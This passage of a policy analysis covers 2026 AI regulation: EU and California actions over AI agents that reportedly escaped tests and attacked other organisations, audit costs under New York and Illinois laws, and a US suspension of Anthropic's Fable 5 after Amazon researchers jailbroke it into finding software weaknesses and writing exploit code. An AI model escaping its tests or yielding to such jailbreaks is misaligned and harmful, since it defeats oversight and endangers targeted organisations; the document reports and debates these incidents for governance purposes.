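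In October the EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered these incidents, since it mainly governs models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official told journalists the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the European market. On that reading, the office could punish an escape but would have little power to inspect an unsafe test beforehand.

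By 4 December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within weeks, according to sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Publicly, it confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet had to prove that a lab's evaluations fell below the state of the art, which will be the real test of Article 55.

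California has gone to court. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. But Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case about public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which are much older grounds than SB 53. (A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or other common rights.)

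A win for Bonta would give some support to holding off on AI legislation, because it would show that general law can punish a reckless test. But the case came four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide it.

### Costs and auditors

Little good public evidence exists on what these laws cost a lab. Publishing a framework is cheap for a company that already has one, but audits will cost more. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an AI audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2023, and an audit of a frontier lab might cost ten times that. A $5 million audit would cost a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold about 1% of its revenue, which is noticeable but bearable, and would be trivial for the biggest labs. Illinois will also charge large labs for the cost of administering its law.

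A shortage of auditors looks like a bigger problem than the fees. If ten labs each needed a team of six for four months, about what Apollo is providing at OpenAI, they would need the equivalent of 20 people working full time for a year. Surely at least 20 people are qualified, but many qualified people work for labs, and others are busy testing models. Accounting firms could check paperwork, though Illinois requires an auditor to have experience working with specialists in frontier safety.

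The independence rule could further shrink the pool of auditors. Illinois might count Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic as a financial interest, and Anthropic would then have to hire a different auditor. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed those standards for other work, and there is still no agreement on what a thorough audit of a safety framework involves. California won't have its register of AI auditors until 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

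More labs may need audits by then. Mondaq cites a projection that the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. One lab can make several of these models, so the number of audits should grow more slowly.

It is too early to say whether the New York and Illinois laws work, because nobody has yet had to comply with their main duties. If every lab passes its Illinois audit in 2028 and the published reports are mostly redacted, the critics will have been right.

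### The June 2026 suspension

The most forceful government action against a model in 2026 was the June export control on foreign users, which did not rely on any of these laws. It led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, three days after releasing them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and had been released only to selected partners.

Officials never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that it most likely rested on a 2018 export law, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

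The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it find weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, an investor close to the White House, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive had refused. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full account.

Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the government's letter contained no details, that the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Mowshowitz points out that Britain's AISI had reported progress towards one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the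 government released no evidence that would let outsiders check either side's account.

Officials gave conflicting explanations of what would end the suspension. Sacks said Anthropic only had to fix the flaw. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could do nothing about. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists other suspected motives, including the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

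Anthropic trained a new filter, and officials lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. Nobody had said beforehand that 99% would be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are too vague to help.

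The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had suspended a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

Anthropic admitted that the industry had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can discover it.

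Amazon's technique shows why agreeing on the criteria isn't enough. According to Anthropic, it added almost nothing to existing tools and worked only narrowly. But it used an ordinary-sounding request, so it might score high for how easy it is to use and discover. Scores of 1, 2, 8 and 7 out of 10, for example, would average a moderate 4.5. Someone who thinks a jailbreak can't be serious unless it adds new capabilities would call the technique trivial. The June proposal didn't say how to combine the scores.

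Ball called the order "cartoonish" and denied that Anthropic deserved it for having asked for regulation. A person can want some rules and still object to this order. Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, saw it as a dangerous move towards political control of computing. Both see the episode as a warning about what officials do with power over models, though the officials here acted without any AI statute.

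Supporters of mandatory review weren't enthusiastic either. Transformer argued that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this was the worst version of a licensing regime. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* treated it as a precedent, because a government willing to block a model over hacking might also stop labs from fully automating AI development. That is possible, but a government that improvises could just as easily ignore the danger next time.

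Anthropic's conclusion was closest to the third camp's. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise thought that without a legislative framework officials would keep stretching laws written for other purposes. Even under such a statute, the government would have needed an accepted way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.
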